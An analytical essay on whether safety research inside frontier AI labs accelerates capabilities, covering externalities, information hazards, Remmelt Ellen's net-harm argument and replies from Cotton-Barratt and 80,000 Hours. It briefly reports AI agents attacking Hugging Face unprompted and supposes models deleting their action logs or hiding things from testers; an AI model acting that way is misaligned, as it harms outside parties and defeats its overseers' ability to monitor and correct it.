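# Does safety research inside AI labs speed up AI capabilities? Side effects, information hazards and simultaneous discovery

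## The question and the terms it needs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They also employ researchers to make those models safe. Critics hold that this research does more to advance AI than to make it safe. Remmelt Ellen made this argument in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that lists jobs at the labs, replied that it disagreed. Others doubt that the research changes the pace of AI much either way, because someone else would soon have had the same ideas.

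### What safety researchers at the labs do

Technical safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and on detecting when those systems are dangerous. It does not include policy work, such as drafting laws. In 2026, the labs' safety researchers work mainly on how to train models, examine their internals, test them and monitor them in use.

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two answers a model gave to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The lab then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If raters regularly prefer an answer that admits doubt about a medicine's dose to one that guesses, the model starts to admit doubt more often.

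Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than by engineers, so its makers cannot simply look up why it gave an answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has recalled that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable "black boxes". In a typical experiment, a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model deals with a certain subject, strengthens or weakens that pattern, and checks whether the answers change.

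An evaluation is a test of an AI model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and OpenAI reported its findings that August. Its evaluations checked, among other things, whether a user could get a model to break its rules and whether the model made up facts. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can cause a specific harm, such as breaking into a computer network.

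Monitoring happens while a model works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second program can read that text and alert a person if, for example, the model plans to delete the log of its actions. According to OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Any of this could have a commercial use. A model that does what people ask is a better product, and when a test exposes a weakness, engineers also learn what to fix.

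### Side effects, time and replaceability

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what its makers want. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean what people can get done with the system. In that broader sense, nearly all successful safety work counts as capabilities work, so there is little to argue about unless the word is used in the narrower sense.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) named this side effect a "capabilities externality", meaning an advance in general capabilities that comes with an attempt to improve safety. In their example, a researcher starts with model A and tries to improve its score on some measure of safety. She might arrive at model B, which is safer by that measure and no more capable than A. If she instead arrives at model C, which is both safer and more capable than A, the extra capability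 is the externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as one example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by matching its confidence more closely to how often it is right, or by more often reporting what it holds to be true. The first is a general improvement, but the other two need not be. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on those two.

They also offer some data on how well image-recognition models detect inputs unlike anything in their training. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection with hardly any change in accuracy. So safety and capability overlap in this case, and researchers can partly avoid the overlap. It is unclear how far this carries over to the large language models of 2026, because a single accuracy score captures much less of what those models can do.

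An externality is an amount of capability. Judging its harm also requires knowing the counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier the capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work. If a lab publishes a training technique in March and an unconnected group would have published it in June, the acceleration is three months, however impressive the technique. A modest technique that nobody else would have found for five years accelerates its small part of the field by five years.

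Replaceability applies the same idea to people. It is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. The standard illustration comes from 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but the difference she makes is smaller than 100 lives saved, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she had turned it down. 80,000 Hours goes on to argue that replaceability matters less than it had previously suggested, because when a skilled person turns down a job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and the post stays empty.

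For a safety researcher at a lab, the discount applies to both the side effect and the safety gain. If a colleague of equal skill would have taken her place, her going there causes little of either. A defender of the labs therefore can't write off the harm because others would have done it and still claim the whole benefit, nor can a critic do the reverse. The discount need not be the same size on both sides, however. Commercial teams have a strong reason to look for a technique that makes models more useful, and may have much less reason to look for one that only makes them safer. Ideas can be replaceable as well as people, since independent researchers sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time.

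Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be a detailed recipe or only the news that something is possible. Bostrom catalogued such hazards but expressly left open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so his paper provides useful terms but no evidence on the size of the problem.

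OpenAI made the comparison itself in November 2026, when it published internal figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He may be right, but he didn't quantify either consideration.

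### Three questions and one sum

People who argue about safety research often treat three separate questions as one: whether the work advances capabilities at all, whether it advances them more than it helps safety, and whether the advance would have happened without it.

Three questions need different evidence: whether a safety method advances capabilities, whether the advance would have come anyway, and whether the safety gain outweighs it. Researchers can test the first by training one model with the method and one without it, then comparing them. The second needs historical evidence about who else was working on the problem and how close they were. The third is the hardest because it requires a common scale for two unlike things, and there is no agreed one. A critic who shows that a safety technique made models more capable has answered only the first question. If a defender then shows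 that a rival lab was two months behind, the side effect was a gain of only two months, but the defender still has to show that the safety gain was worth it.

A simple sum puts the pieces in their places. Let risk mean the probability of a catastrophe from AI, in percentage points. Then for any piece of safety research:

change in risk = (months of counterfactual acceleration × risk added per month) − (risk removed by the safety gain)

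If the result is negative, the research made the world safer on net. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and a technique removes 0.3 points.

| Months of acceleration | Risk added | Risk removed | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The technique and its safety benefit are the same in every row. Only the number of months changes, and that determines whether the technique reduces or increases risk overall. The break-even point is the risk removed divided by the risk added per month, which is three months with these numbers. Two people can therefore agree on a technique's value for safety and still disagree about whether its inventors should have worked on it, because one thinks a rival would have found it within weeks and the other thinks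 within a year.

The sum simplifies by treating every month as equally dangerous and the safety gain as separate from the capability gain. A more capable model may be safer in some respects. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a system able to plan further ahead might also act more prudently. The sum also counts only risk and leaves out benefits. If AI brings cures for diseases, a month of acceleration brings them a month sooner.

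### Whether faster progress adds risk

Everything above assumes that the risk added per month is greater than zero. If it is zero, the first half of the sum is also zero, and capabilities externalities do no harm, whatever their size.

The usual argument for the premise is that researchers need time to learn how to control strong systems and legislators need time to write rules, so reaching those systems a month sooner leaves a month less to prepare. Bostrom gives an older version of this argument, about weapons. In his example, a country is far ahead of its enemies but cannot keep its inventions secret for more than about one generation of technology. If it invents faster, its lead does not grow, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country does best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The example depends on the lead being comfortable, and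 a lab with a rival close behind may not be able to slow down.

Some people do not accept that faster AI progress is dangerous, or do not think that the danger should decide the matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the overall effect of greater capabilities on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. These last two objections are about who gains from a slowdown, and someone could hold either and still believe that speed is dangerous.

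The proposal they were rejecting came from the head of a frontier lab. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, so that the prevention of risks has time to keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if the labs spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their makers intend. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would also use the time for interpretability and more testing. This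 work is largely the same research whose side effects are in dispute.

Amodei proposed slowing AI progress rather than halting it. Outside evaluators would first work inside each lab, then companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then other governments would be brought into the coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed writing speed limits and pacing into law. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also granted that a company that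 leads the industry to set an example of safety "also accelerates the field".

Amodei's support for an agreed limit on speed may be self-interested, since he runs a company near the front of the race and a limit might favour whoever is ahead when it begins. But he has also long argued that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier, which is harder to defend if speed is dangerous. He is making an informed judgement that the risk added per month is well above zero, though he offers no measurement of it.

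Amodei does not think this was always so. He writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. If he is right, the date of a side effect matters as well as its size. Suppose a safety team's discovery in 2022 brought every later model forward by three months. The period between the first models worth studying and the first critically dangerous ones, which on Amodei's reasoning is when the useful work gets done, would have stayed the same length. A discovery in 2026 that shortened that period by three months would do far more harm. This reasoning is incomplete, because legislators, and researchers who don't need strong models for their work, lose three months in either case.

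## The case that safety research inside labs does net harm

In February 2024, Remmelt Ellen posted his argument on two online forums used by many people who work on AI risk. He claimed that a technical safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm "on expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes. The post is barely a page long, and he explained most of his reasoning later, in replies to readers. He gave four reasons: safety methods can't catch up with the growth of the models, safety work feeds capabilities work, competition pushes research towards products, and a visible safety effort gives a lab a good reputation it hasn't earned.

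### Why safety methods might never catch up

Ellen calls his first reason "interactive complexity". A large model reacts differently to different inputs, and its outputs have effects in hospitals, schools, software and elsewhere. Safety researchers look for general methods to contain these reactions and effects while other engineers at the same company make the models bigger and connect them to more of the outside world. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of things interacting. Ten connected programs form 45 pairs that might go wrong together, and a hundred form 4,950.

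He does think safety research can make a big difference for a small model with one purpose and a known group of users. Makers of planes, medical devices and even kitchen appliances decide what a machine is for before they try to make it safe, and he would welcome lab employees who narrowed the uses of their models in the same way. He expects the labs' leaders to refuse, because they want systems that everyone can use for everything. He holds that nobody will achieve enough control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most of the work people do. He places current general-purpose models somewhere between small single-purpose models and AGI.

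Most of the case depends on this premise, and Ellen gives little support for it. The growth in interactions shows that nobody can check them all, but engineers often make a system safer without checking every interaction, for example by limiting which files and accounts it can access. When a reader pressed him, Ellen appealed to fundamental limits in control theory, the study of how to steer systems. He mentioned that the researcher Anders Sandberg was looking into them, but Ellen cited no result in that exchange. Even a proof that nobody can control an arbitrarily powerful system might tell us little about the next few generations of models, and some of his critics hope only to get through those generations safely.

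### How safety work feeds capabilities work

Ellen mentions the commercial route in a single sentence, saying that techniques for inspecting and aligning models can help engineers turn them into products. A newly trained language model continues a text in whatever direction its training data suggest, so it may respond to a customer's question with another question or an insult. A bank would not let its clients use such a model. A safety team then finds a way to make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests. The team does this to make the model less dangerous, but it also makes the model useful to the bank. The lab then sells the model and uses the income, and the investment it attracts, to pay for the chips and engineers needed to build a more capable successor. Critics usually cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, as an example.

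A safety method can do this kind of harm even if its capabilities externality is zero. It could leave a model's abilities unchanged and still lead to the next model being built sooner, by making the current one fit to sell.

How much sooner a better product brings the next model depends on how short of money the lab is. Ellen thinks labs are shorter of money than they appear. He describes managers constantly looking for investment or profitable products to cover salaries and computing, and he notes that DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, a loss only a large parent company could carry. But that example also weakens his argument, because a lab whose owner or investors will pay for the next model anyway gains less time from a better product.

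Ellen's other route is the information hazard. Suppose a safety researcher wonders whether a model could finish a week-long project by dividing it among copies of itself. To test this fairly, she writes software that lets the copies pass messages and improves it until they work well together. The copies succeed, and she reports this inside the company because her colleagues have to guard against it. A product engineer now knows that copies can share a project this way, which may be all he needs to build such a system. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. If the engineer had already known of the possibility but never thought it worth his time, the report would be an attention hazard, because it would draw his attention to it. He also works on the same models as she does and can probably ask her for the code.

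A promise not to publish doesn't stop this, because researchers share findings in conversation. Derek Shiller, who questioned the argument in the discussion under Ellen's post, thought it good for capabilities researchers to eat lunch every day with someone who worries about safety. But at those lunches they would also hear about that person's findings.

Ellen named no capability that had spread in this way. When a reader objected that most discoveries have several competitors close behind, he replied that, in his opinion, a smart specialist in capability risks might well think of mechanisms nobody else had noticed. He came closer to an example in 2025, when he quoted the journalist Karen Hao's account of Geoffrey Irving, a safety research lead at OpenAI who moved to DeepMind in 2019. Irving brought a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models, and circulated it at DeepMind.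 An unpublished idea did travel with a safety researcher in this case, but the memo was about a promising direction, not a danger, and according to Hao, DeepMind was persuaded to put more resources into scaling by the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-3 model.

### Competitive pressure

Ellen writes that safety researchers may not get to keep doing safety research, because their managers can give them other work and they must do it or lose their jobs. He adds that long hours among highly paid colleagues are bad for anyone's judgement about safety. His evidence concerns the companies as a whole. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, to do research with commercial uses. OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT. Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. All three companies were moving towards products, but this doesn't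 show that their safety teams were too.

Only a footnote in the post deals with safety researchers directly. In it, Ellen wrote that he had heard Google managers were forcing DeepMind's safety researchers to spend some of their hours getting the Gemini model ready for launch, but that he could not confirm it. When a reader asked how he knew, he said he had heard it from one person, who had heard it from another with connections at DeepMind, and he asked anyone with contacts there to check. The claim is hearsay and deserves very little weight.

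Jacob Coxon gives better testimony about the pressure itself. He spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, then resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would behave as responsibly. His account supports Ellen's description of the companies, but it doesn't show whether managers divert safety teams to other work.

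### Which reasons could make the effect negative

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Ellen's post that a safety job is worth less than it seems if safety methods can't catch up or if competition distorts the work, but he found it hard to see how either could make the job harmful. He thought the undeserved good name could in principle make it harmful, and that the side effects on capabilities could to some extent, though he doubted that these side effects were large enough. Ellen agreed that a failure to catch up could reduce the job's benefit towards zero but not make it negative.

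Competitive pressure may be a little worse than Cotton-Barratt allows, because a safety researcher whose managers move her to product work is then doing capabilities work. But the lab could probably have hired someone else to do it, so she may add little to the acceleration.

The reasons also reinforce each other. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, three months of acceleration cancel the benefit of a technique that removes 0.3 points. If Ellen is right about catching up and the same technique removes only 0.01 points, about three days are enough, so almost any side effect would outweigh the benefit. Someone who shares his pessimism about safety methods therefore needs very little evidence of acceleration to agree with his conclusion, but Ellen doesn't provide nearly enough to justify it without that pessimism.

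### Actual and perceived safety

In his answers to Cotton-Barratt, Ellen focused mainly on how safety research improves a lab's reputation. He distinguished actual safety, which depends on what a system does to people and the world, from perceived safety, which is how safe people believe it to be, largely from what others tell them. A lab needs perceived safety to stay in business, because if the public came to see its systems as dangerous, staff would leave, customers would stop buying and regulators would step in. Ellen thinks safety researchers can do little for actual safety but a lot for perceived safety, because they fix the faults that customers notice and make a general solution seem to be on its way. People who might otherwise restrict the lab then leave it alone. He compares AI labs to the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which found ways to hide the harms of their products.

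This is a net harm only if safety research is futile and outside restriction is achievable. If governments would leave the labs alone whatever the public thought, a lab's good reputation would do much less harm. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that restriction is at least difficult. Ellen also did not point to a regulator or investor who had relaxed because of a lab's safety research.

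When Anthropic amended a core safety principle as competition grew, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and was now dropping it. If she is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety was partly advertising. But if the company could drop that image, perhaps it was not relying on it to keep regulators away.

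Recruitment is easier to document. In 2023 Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineer at Anthropic under AI safety. The organisation eventually removed two of the jobs he named but defended listing non-safety jobs at the labs in general. People who used the board to find work reducing risk could therefore end up helping a lab grow.

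The argument is harder to turn into career advice. Cotton-Barratt doubted that outsiders can tell a strong safety team from a weak one, in which case adding or losing one good researcher barely changes how safe the lab looks. Ellen called this a fair argument and said he would think about it. His better answer, given elsewhere, is that individual careers are the wrong thing to judge. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict this work. He also said that the presence of safety staff might still turn out "net good" if they publicly exposed bad practices at their own companies.

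A related argument is that safety research can do harm even when it succeeds. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow deployment until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure enough that leaders would deploy anyway. Suppose researchers need three years to fix a legible problem and four to fix an illegible one. The leaders wait for the legible fix and deploy one year too soon. If extra researchers finish the legible fix in one year, the leaders deploy three years too soon. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative value, and that effort is best spent making illegible problems legible. He reached this view while trying to understand why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One reader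 pointed out that Dai's conclusion still allows for working at a lab, since a person could join Anthropic to make neglected problems legible to its employees.

Dai's and Ellen's arguments both depend on visible danger slowing AI down. Another of Dai's readers doubted that it would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". But Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for slower progress in 2026. His call is weaker evidence than actual restraint would be, but it suggests that some leaders respond to dangers they can see.

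### Anthropic's founders

In September 2025 Ellen wrote about eight people who had worked together at OpenAI, most of them on scaling or releasing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He called them moderate accelerationists because, in his view, they sped AI up while giving safety as the reason. Amodei's safety work, for instance, created a need for more capable models. He wanted to try human feedback on a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and because none existed, he helped build bigger ones. Members of the group also published work on how performance improves with scale, and then started a company that competed with OpenAI.

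Ellen answers three justifications the group gave. The first was that somebody else would have scaled up language models soon anyway. He replies that Google's head of AI research couldn't get the company's executives to commit to one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese investors waited for ChatGPT too. The second was that a lead would give the group time to make the models safe before release. Ellen replies that each paper and demonstration alerted competitors, and that OpenAI's management released GPT-3 commercially sooner than Amodei had wanted. The third was that if AI progressed slowly while chips kept improving, there would be an overhang of idle hardware that someone could later use for a sudden jump. Ellen replies that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least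 a few years.

Ellen says he was writing a countercase, not a balanced analysis. The bigger limitation is that most of the acceleration he describes came from training larger models, which is capabilities work whatever the motive. His history shows how concern about safety can lead people into such work, but it is much weaker evidence about researchers who study models that others have built. He wrote that he was not necessarily against interpretability, which is closer to the research in dispute, but he objected to the way its promoters implied that safety would catch up.

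He plays down the safety benefit of human feedback because he thinks customers and regulators would have forced any leading company to make similar adjustments to its models. But then that company would have gained the commercial benefit too, so the safety researchers who developed the technique sped up capabilities less than he suggests. His argument about scaling is stronger because he gives reasons to think nobody else was about to do it.

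### If only the careful labs adopt safety methods

Ellen accuses a safety-minded lab of speeding up the race. There is a separate argument in which careful labs slow down and the others win. It appears in *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, where "P(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe, and it applies to safety research outside the labs as well as inside them. It has four premises:

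1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of the standards that safety researchers propose than reckless labs will.

Suppose two labs each take five months to build a model, and new safety tests add half a month at the cautious one. After ten models the cautious lab is five months behind, which is the time it takes to build a model. The gap then widens, because the leader attracts more investment and has better models to help build the next ones. The safety research has therefore helped a reckless lab take the lead. With weaker research, the cautious lab would have had fewer tests to run and might have kept up. The post recommends working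 towards strong research combined with laws that bind every lab, because the labs would then all slow down together. The post does not consider strong laws with weak research.

The post's author rightly calls the premise that caution slows a lab down "perhaps the weakest". Caution can slow a lab because tests use computing power, a failed test can mean retraining, and a cautious lab may turn down profitable contracts. The author cites Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which stops US federal contractors from using its products. But the author also grants that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, so the predicted gap in capabilities had not appeared at the time of writing. Business customers might prefer a safer supplier, and a serious accident could set a reckless lab back further than any test would.

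The premise is also hard to reconcile with Ellen's commercial argument. If a safety method makes a model easier to sell, the lab that adopts it gains money and speed, so reckless labs have good reason to copy it. The same method can't mainly speed up its adopters and also mainly slow them down. A critic could still apply the two arguments to different methods. Every lab would adopt training that makes a model obey instructions, and all of them would speed up, while only cautious labs would add a month of testing, and they would fall behind. For any particular piece of research, the critic has to say which effect they expect.

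Even if all four premises hold, the remedy is more advocacy, preferably without any cut in research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar recommendation without claiming that research does harm. It puts the ratio in American AI safety at about 3.6 researchers per advocate, and reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Those figures are a reason to think one more person would do more good in advocacy than in research, but they aren't evidence that the existing researchers are doing harm.

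## The case that the work is worth its side effects

Owen Cotton-Barratt's main objection to Remmelt Ellen's post was its implication that the world would be better off if labs spent less on safety, which follows if safety research inside a lab does net harm. Cotton-Barratt couldn't rule this out, but he called it "galaxy-brained", a term for a cleverly argued conclusion that is probably wrong. He wanted robust arguments before he would take it seriously, and he didn't think Ellen's came close.

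Derek Shiller asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at the three labs worked on safety. Ellen said it depended on the work, and welcomed work that narrows a model's uses. But where safety researchers have no hope of keeping up with the growth of the models, Ellen would prefer that labs didn't hire them and admitted to the public that they were "recklessly scaling ahead". Ellen therefore accepts that much of the safety research labs do would be better left undone.

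The implication doesn't refute Ellen. Filtered cigarettes reassured many smokers while doing little to protect them, and the public might have been better off if tobacco companies had never sold them. But that judgement rests on decades of data about smoking and illness. Ellen has no comparable data for AI labs, so Cotton-Barratt was right to ask for more than a plausible story.

### Access, experience and culture

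Cotton-Barratt also listed three benefits that Ellen had left out: access to the best models, what a lab learns by doing safety work, and influence on the lab's culture.

An outside researcher can usually only question a lab's released model. An employee may also be able to examine the model's internals, change how the lab trains it, and study the next model months before its release. If that model has learned to hide something from its testers, she might discover this before any customer uses it. Ellen replied that access is of little use when safety research can't succeed at this scale, though an employee who saw bad practices might leak them. His reply depends on his premise that safety methods can't catch up. Anyone who thinks research on current models is useful should count access as an advantage, especially for the newest models, whose internals outsiders can't see.

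The benefit of experience is easiest to see in an emergency. A lab that has tested five generations of models for dangerous capabilities would have staff who know how to run the tests and managers who are used to waiting for the results. A lab without that history would have to learn this in the weeks after a frightening discovery. Ellen thinks a company in a competitive market mostly learns how to gain profit and power, because the people who want power most tend to reach the top. That is a reason to expect the experienced lab to use its experience badly, but a lab with no experience would hardly do better.

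Cotton-Barratt made the cultural argument in general terms. It seemed obvious to him that we should be more hopeful if the people building a powerful technology spend time with people who worry about large-scale risks. The worriers would understand the situation better and might make better plans, and the builders would take troubling behavior by a system more seriously. Ellen compared this to exchanges between American and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. He granted that it would count against his conclusion if safety researchers persuaded colleagues to stop scaling dangerous systems, but he hadn't seen them do so.

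On LessWrong, the other forum where Ellen posted his argument, a reader took the cultural point further, arguing that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a lab where some staff keep warning of disaster will end up more worried than one where nobody does. The reader even recommended capabilities jobs for this reason, because colleagues can dismiss a warning from someone whose whole job is safety more easily than one from an engineer who builds the models.

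But safety staff and engineers can influence each other. Engineers usually outnumber safety staff and can make them less worried about the risks. Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic also suggests that worry alone may not change much, since he says its staff understand the risks and race anyway.

Shiller added a benefit that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Unlike an outsider, an employee can see flagrant recklessness and expose it. Even if she fails to prevent a disaster, she can leave a record of internal concerns. Ellen said this was "the crux" for him, and in 2024 he didn't yet know of a researcher who had blown the whistle on their own lab. A reader on LessWrong replied that nobody had done so because models were not yet dangerous enough. Ellen thought that waiting for proof of an extinction risk would mean waiting too long, and wanted employees to reveal present harms, such as the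 use of copyrighted data and the treatment of low-paid data workers. Coxon's public criticism is the kind of act Shiller had in mind, although Coxon trained models and was not on a safety team.

### Whether a safety team protects more than it reassures

Cotton-Barratt eventually summarized Ellen as arguing that better work by a safety team raises the lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety, and that this harm outweighs the rest of what the team does. Ellen called it a great summary. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion follows if the premise is true, but he was far less confident in the premise.

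One of Cotton-Barratt's reasons was that safety methods may only need to work for a while. He hoped for techniques good enough to keep the next few generations of models under control until AI systems could do crucial safety research themselves. He didn't expect these techniques to work on arbitrarily powerful systems. Ellen asked whether he would prefer an argument that also covered every later phase. He said he would, but that a method can be useful without one. His argument is the stronger one. A flood wall that will hold for ten years is worth building if the people behind it can use those years to move. But his hope depends on AI systems becoming good and trustworthy safety researchers in time.

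Cotton-Barratt also questioned whether good safety work is reassuring. A team that monitors a lab's models for dangerous capabilities might find some, and so alarm regulators and investors while there was still time to act. Ellen thought such a team was great marketing, because it implies that the company's AI is powerful enough to need one. Events since 2024 fit Cotton-Barratt's view somewhat better. OpenAI's public admission that its models have become harder to monitor is unlikely to reassure a regulator. It might still impress an investor, though, and Ellen's argument requires only that some of the lab's outside supporters be impressed.

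Neither man offered data on what regulators, investors or customers believe about any lab's safety team, or on whether the team's work changed those beliefs, so Ellen's premise about perceived safety is a conjecture. The benefits of safety research inside labs are also hard to measure, but some, such as access to unreleased models, clearly exist, even if their size is uncertain.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

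Benjamin Hilton replied to Ellen on behalf of 80,000 Hours. He said the organisation disagreed, and that for some of its readers the best career step could be a job at a lab, even one outside safety. He referred Ellen to a career review he had written in June 2023.

The review is more hesitant than the reply, with an overall verdict of "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours called broadly advancing AI capabilities "probably harmful", because it leaves society less time to reduce the risks. But it also argued that a careful lab at the front of the field could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, while a careless or unlucky one could cause one. It considered the three leading labs of 2023 reasonably inclined towards safety but wasn't sure that any of them struck the right balance, and it declined to recommend one over another.

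It expects many jobs at the labs mainly to reduce risk. Besides safety research, it lists protecting models from theft and writing internal rules for testing them. It advises against jobs that make training very large models more efficient, unless the applicant is very confident that the lab is a force for good. It is nearly as wary of marketing and fundraising jobs. It also discourages people from working at the labs if they are unusually sensitive to social pressure or couldn't afford to resign, and suggests saving enough to live on for six to twelve months.

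According to the review, the biggest effect of the job for people early in their careers is probably on themselves. They gain skills, contacts and a credential, and do little good or harm directly. This defence of lab work can hold even if the lab isn't good or doesn't listen to its staff, but it depends on people later using what they have learned to reduce risk. The review gives no figures on how many do.

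Hilton put more weight on these skills than on influence. A reader described a common plan to join a lab as an engineer, build skills, and push the company towards safer decisions when it matters. Hilton thought this reasonable for many people, but said he was more sceptical about their ability to push the company. That is a significant concession from a defender of lab jobs, because the cultural argument relies on that ability.

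Ellen found some of the review's claims unsupported. For example, he questioned the basis for its claim that much of the work that makes models more useful, such as aligning existing language models, probably doesn't make them more dangerous. The review gives no evidence for this. He also complained that people could apply for jobs through the 80,000 Hours job board without seeing the review. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that the board had linked to it since June 2023, but staff had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks earlier and had now restored them.

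Another critic compared the review to an article asking whether to work for a leading oil company. Hilton replied that greenhouse gases are clearly harmful, while advances in AI capabilities are not clearly good or bad overall, and that a careful lab might greatly reduce the risk of extinction. Greg Colbourn, a commenter, answered that the companies should first have to show this is possible, since their technology looked fundamentally uncontrollable to him. Like Ellen and Cotton-Barratt, Hilton and Colbourn disagreed mostly about whether anyone can make such systems safe.

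### What eleven experts said

The review drew on a survey by 80,000 Hours, whose *Anonymous advice* gives the answers in full. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. It chose people it thought were well informed and knew to have a range of views.

Four of the eleven advise against such jobs by default. One writes that there is no plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and that it is unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or to make AI companies look profitable. The other seven are open to these jobs, nearly all with conditions. For example, one would approve of a junior job for learning skills, but only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk.

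The seven experts who are open to it most often mention the skills a person gains and the influence she may have on the lab. Several also argue that one person adds very little to capabilities. One says that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher makes the field about one six-thousandth larger. This expert thinks a worried person in the field is likely to benefit safety by much more than that, but doesn't extend the argument to decisions about a whole lab or a major funder.

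That calculation assumes a researcher of average importance. One of the four opponents says that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that the best researchers account for a large share of progress. A frontier lab tries to hire those people. The estimate of one six-thousandth may be about right for a typical applicant, but it could be much too low for the few most talented.

The most common objection is the loss of time for safety research. Some experts also fear that publicity from a published advance or an exciting demonstration will draw in more companies and money, which could speed up AI by much more than the advance itself. Two of the more favourable experts raise a third concern, that the job changes the person. One says that people at capabilities labs tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to wishful reasoning and conformity.

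The survey asked about capabilities jobs, but Ellen's claim is about safety jobs. The experts agree more about safety work that happens to advance capabilities. One supporter of such work says that a complete solution to AI safety must include areas mixed with capabilities. Among the four opponents, one writes that much of the most promising alignment research has implications for capabilities, and that joining a team that truly cares about alignment is probably helpful even at an often-criticised lab. Another accepts capabilities advances that follow necessarily from the most urgent alignment work, provided the researchers keep them private. So several people who think advancing AI is very dangerous still don't conclude that safety researchers should stay out of the labs.

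The eleven answers are more useful for the reasons they give than as a measure of opinion in the field. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, half of those people didn't reply, and the answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell which respondents drew a salary from a lab.

### The cost of avoiding every side effect

Refusing all safety work that advances capabilities would be a stricter policy than any of the experts proposed. The general argument against it is that it would give up the most realistic approaches to safety for a small delay.

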